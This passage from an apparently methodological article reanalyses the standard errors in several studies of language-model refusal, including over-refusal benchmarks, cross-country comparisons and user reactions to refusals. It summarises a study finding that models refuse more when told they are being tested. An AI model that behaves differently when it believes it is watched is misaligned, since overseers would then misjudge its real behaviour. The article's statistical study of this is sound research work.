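Every topic and every model appears on both sides of each comparison, so differences in their overall strictness cancel under either clustering. But the difference between the two sides varies greatly from model to model, which makes the standard errors clustered by model three to four times as large as those clustered by topic.

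With models as clusters, the p-value for organising rises from below 0.001 to about 0.10. The China effect remains significant, at about 0.007. The paper's bootstrap p-value for the China effect is below 0.001, which is too low under the formula in its appendix. The bootstrap draws one of six weights for each model. All four models get the same weight in one draw out of 216, and those draws reproduce the observed t-statistic exactly, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.005.

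The same paper also includes a predictor that is constant within each model, the developer's country. Four Chinese and four American models answered 58 political and 58 other harmful prompts. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 points more on the political prompts than on the others. If all the responses were independent, the standard error would be 4.1 points and the evidence would look very strong. Treating each model's difference between the two kinds of prompt as one observation gives a standard error of about 13.4 points, 3.3 times as large (own calculation). A randomisation test over all 70 ways to assign the country labels gives a p-value of 0.24. Leaving out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changes the estimate to −0.9 points. These results match the prediction for a provider comparison.

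In the other study with several clusterings, refusal is the predictor, not the outcome. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. The method compares conversations in which a model refused a prompt with conversations in which it answered a very similar one. Each estimate covers one model and one pool of conversations, so the clusters are users or groups of near-identical prompts, not models. The table shows three of the 13 main estimates, in percentage points.

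| Model | Effect of a refusal | Independent | By user | By prompt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 6.0 to 10.3 | −5.9 to 22.2 | 0.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 | −14.6 to −12.2 | −19.7 to −7.1 | −18.3 to −8.5 |
| GPT-4o (riskier prompts) | −2.9 | −4.1 to −1.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, clustering by user makes the standard error 6.55 times as large, a design effect of 43. The 29,936 conversations come from 10,130 users, an average of about three each. If every user had exactly three, Kish's formula would give a design effect of at most 3. A small number of very active users must therefore account for much of the variance.

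Kireyev found that after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request, 78% of these users' non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated it. The effect of a refusal shrank from 8.2 to 1.9 points when the comparison used only pairs of conversations from different users, so it seems to vary between users.

Nine of the estimates have intervals clustered by user as well as by prompt group. The user-clustered interval is wider in five cases and the prompt-clustered one in four. Refusal varies within both kinds of cluster, so nobody could have predicted from the design alone which would be wider. No clustered interval is noticeably narrower than the corresponding interval that assumes independence. Ten of the 13 effects are statistically significant under independence, and seven remain significant with clustering by user, or by prompt group where the logs don't identify users.

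### Prompts as clusters and as blocks

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies the theory directly in a study unrelated to refusal. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems present businesses. Four models with web search answered 120 prompts five times each. The prompts asked for an estate agent, a car seller or an insurance broker, and the outcome was whether the response named a particular person.

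The intraclass correlation (ICC) within prompts was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 responses are equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Żatuchin uses such design effects to widen the uncertainty in comparisons between prompts. On nine pairs of translated prompts, for example, the models named someone in 36.7% of responses to English prompts and 15.6% of responses to local-language prompts. The correction raises the p-value for this difference from 0.000007 to 0.074.

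All four models answered every prompt, so the study compares models by treating each prompt as a block and shuffling the 20 outcomes within it to see how large a difference chance could produce. It doesn't apply the design effect to these comparisons. This is consistent with the prediction for model comparisons but doesn't test it, because the study doesn't compute a second standard error for the same comparison.

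Shuffling tests whether the models behave identically on every prompt, but it gives no margin of error for the average gap on new prompts. It also treats a model's five answers to a prompt as interchangeable with any other model's, although a model's repeated answers tend to agree. If each model's five answers were always identical, correcting for this would divide the test statistics by √5. The difference between Grok and Gemini would fall from 13.5 standard errors to 6.0, which is still decisive, and the difference between Perplexity and GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from 5.8 to 2.6 (own calculation).

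A mixed model in the same paper has a more serious problem. It gives an odds ratio of 0.30 for local-language prompts, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.38, which implies a standard error of 0.12. But it also estimates that prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1.30 on the log-odds scale. With 36 local-language and 84 English prompts, the standard error should be at least

1.30 × √(1/36 + 1/84) ≈ 0.26

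and the interval roughly 0.18 to 0.50 (own calculation). The paper fitted the model with variational Bayes, a fast approximation that often understates uncertainty. Adding a random term for prompts is therefore no guarantee that the interval reflects them.

The clearest evidence on effect variation comes from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which clusters only by prompt. The researchers asked whether models refuse more often when they believe they are being tested. Four models answered 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English and five Indian languages, either with no added note or with one of four notes. The researchers fitted GEE with an exchangeable working correlation, which they estimated at 0.45 for responses to the same harmful prompt.

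Each note accompanied every prompt, so the predictor varies within prompts. If a note had the same effect on every prompt, the design effect would be about 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and the standard error would be 0.74 times the one that assumes independence. The table compares prompt-clustered standard errors, derived from the published intervals for harmful prompts, with standard errors that assume independence, based on the average refusal rates (own calculation).

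| Added note | Rise in refusals, points | Odds ratio | Standard error by prompt | Independence standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | 2.5 | 1.16 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.6 |
| A safety team reviews the logs | 7.1 | 1.58 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.9 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety test | 9.0 | 1.82 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 1.1 |
| The conversation is a scored safety test | 13.8 | 2.85 | 0.094 | 0.058 | 1.6 |

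Clustering by prompt narrows the interval for the weakest note and widens it for the strongest. The weakest note hardly changes anything, so its effect can't vary much. The strongest changes many answers, but only on prompts that the models didn't already refuse. The prompts, models and clustering are the same in all four rows, so little besides the size and spread of the effect can explain the pattern. (The first ratio is even lower than 0.74, probably because one model's answers to the same prompt in the same language are more alike than the average correlation of 0.45 suggests.)

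These intervals apply only to the four models tested. With the strongest note, refusals rose by 10.5, 18.4, 15.7 and 10.5 points in those models. Treating the four models as a sample from a larger group gives an interval of about 7.5 to 20 points for the average rise (own calculation).

The same calculation makes a bigger difference for *SomaliBench Eval*, where four models' refusal rates were 93, 78, 71 and 40 points higher in English than in Somali. The paper's bootstrap over prompts gives margins of 5 to 10 points. The average gap is 70.5 points, and its margin is about 35 points when models are treated as the sample. Every prompt and every model was tested in both languages, but the choice of models affects the margin far more than the choice of prompts because the gap differs so much between models.

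### A study without clustering

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested whether six AI systems would write justifications for digital abuse. The researchers built 320 scenarios with five wordings each, for 1,600 prompts per system. In the first stage, their chi-square tests and logistic regressions treated every prompt as an independent observation.

This hardly matters for the comparison between systems. Four systems refused less than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. No plausible correlation between prompts could explain so large a gap on this kind of request.

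Comparisons between scenarios are less certain. ChatGPT complied with 49 of 320 requests about a spouse or live-in partner (15.3%) and 11 of 320 about a stranger (3.4%). The odds ratio is about 5.1, with an interval of 2.6 to 10 under independence. Each scenario has a bundle of five rewordings that all describe the same relationship. If the rewordings in a bundle always produced the same outcome, the standard error would be √5 times as large and the interval would be 1.1 to 23 (own calculation). The correct interval lies between these two.

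Part of the study does take shared wording into account. Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the relationship and compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often, and Claude 10.8 times as often, when the prompt mentioned an intimate partner. Because each pair acts as a block, differences in how provocative the requests are can't produce the result. The researchers deliberately chose more pairs from scenarios in which the systems had complied before, so the ratios describe those scenarios better than the full set.

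### Earlier ratios and current software

Miller's 2024 paper gives ratios of 3.05 for DROP, 1.88 for MGSM and 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading exam with several questions per passage. Each is for one model's average score, with related questions as clusters, so Kish's formula applies. MGSM has ten translations of each question, so its ratio implies an ICC of (1.88² − 1)/9, or about 0.28 (own calculation).

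When two models answer the same questions, differences between the questions partly cancel, so applying one of Miller's ratios to a comparison of the two models would usually be a mistake. The ratios also can't show what happens when the models are the clusters.

Evaluation software has mostly followed the same approach. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, can compute a standard error clustered by one variable, such as the passage or the bundle. It does this for one model's results at a time, so it can't cluster by model. To compare providers, the analyst has to combine all the models' results in one table and use a general statistics package.

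### A replication with public data

None of these studies fits a predictor that varies between models and one that varies between prompts in the same regression, and then clusters both ways. Garg and colleagues have released all 47,880 of their judged responses, which makes this test possible. An analyst could

1. put each response in one row, with its model, its original prompt and whether it was a refusal, and give all translations of a prompt the same prompt number;
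2. fit an ordinary logistic regression of refusal on two predictors, whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model is one of the two Qwen models;
3. keep the coefficients and compute their standard errors under independence, by prompt and by model;
4. check whether the clustering with the larger standard error changes from one predictor to the other.

The published tables allow a forecast. Each prompt has 120 responses, and the within-prompt correlations are 0.45 for harmful and 0.31 for benign prompts. Kish's formula gives design effects of about 54.6 and 37.9. The two groups' variances under independence are 0.00028 and 0.00058, so the prompt-clustered standard error for the harmful coefficient should be about

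√(0.00028 × 54.6 + 0.00058 × 37.9) ≈ 0.19

The other clustered values come from the models' average refusal rates and the published intervals for differences between models (own calculation).

| Predictor | Independent | By prompt | By model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign prompt | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Qwen or another model | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Clustering by prompt should therefore give the wider interval for the first predictor, and clustering by model should give the wider interval for the second. The swap is small because these four models refuse at similar rates and differ in how strongly they separate harmful from benign prompts. With only two models in each group, the value of 0.08 is very imprecise, and a small-sample correction would raise it to about 0.11.

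A larger and more varied panel, such as the 26-model subset of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, would make a stronger test. The predictors could be the developer's country and the prompt's category, as long as the analyst chooses them before looking at the refusal rates. The analyst should also measure how much each difference varies between clusters. If the swap does not appear even though the differences are nearly constant, the theory is wrong. If it does not appear because one difference varies a lot, as with the Chinese models' reactions to requests to organise, the formula that includes effect variation should still predict the widths.
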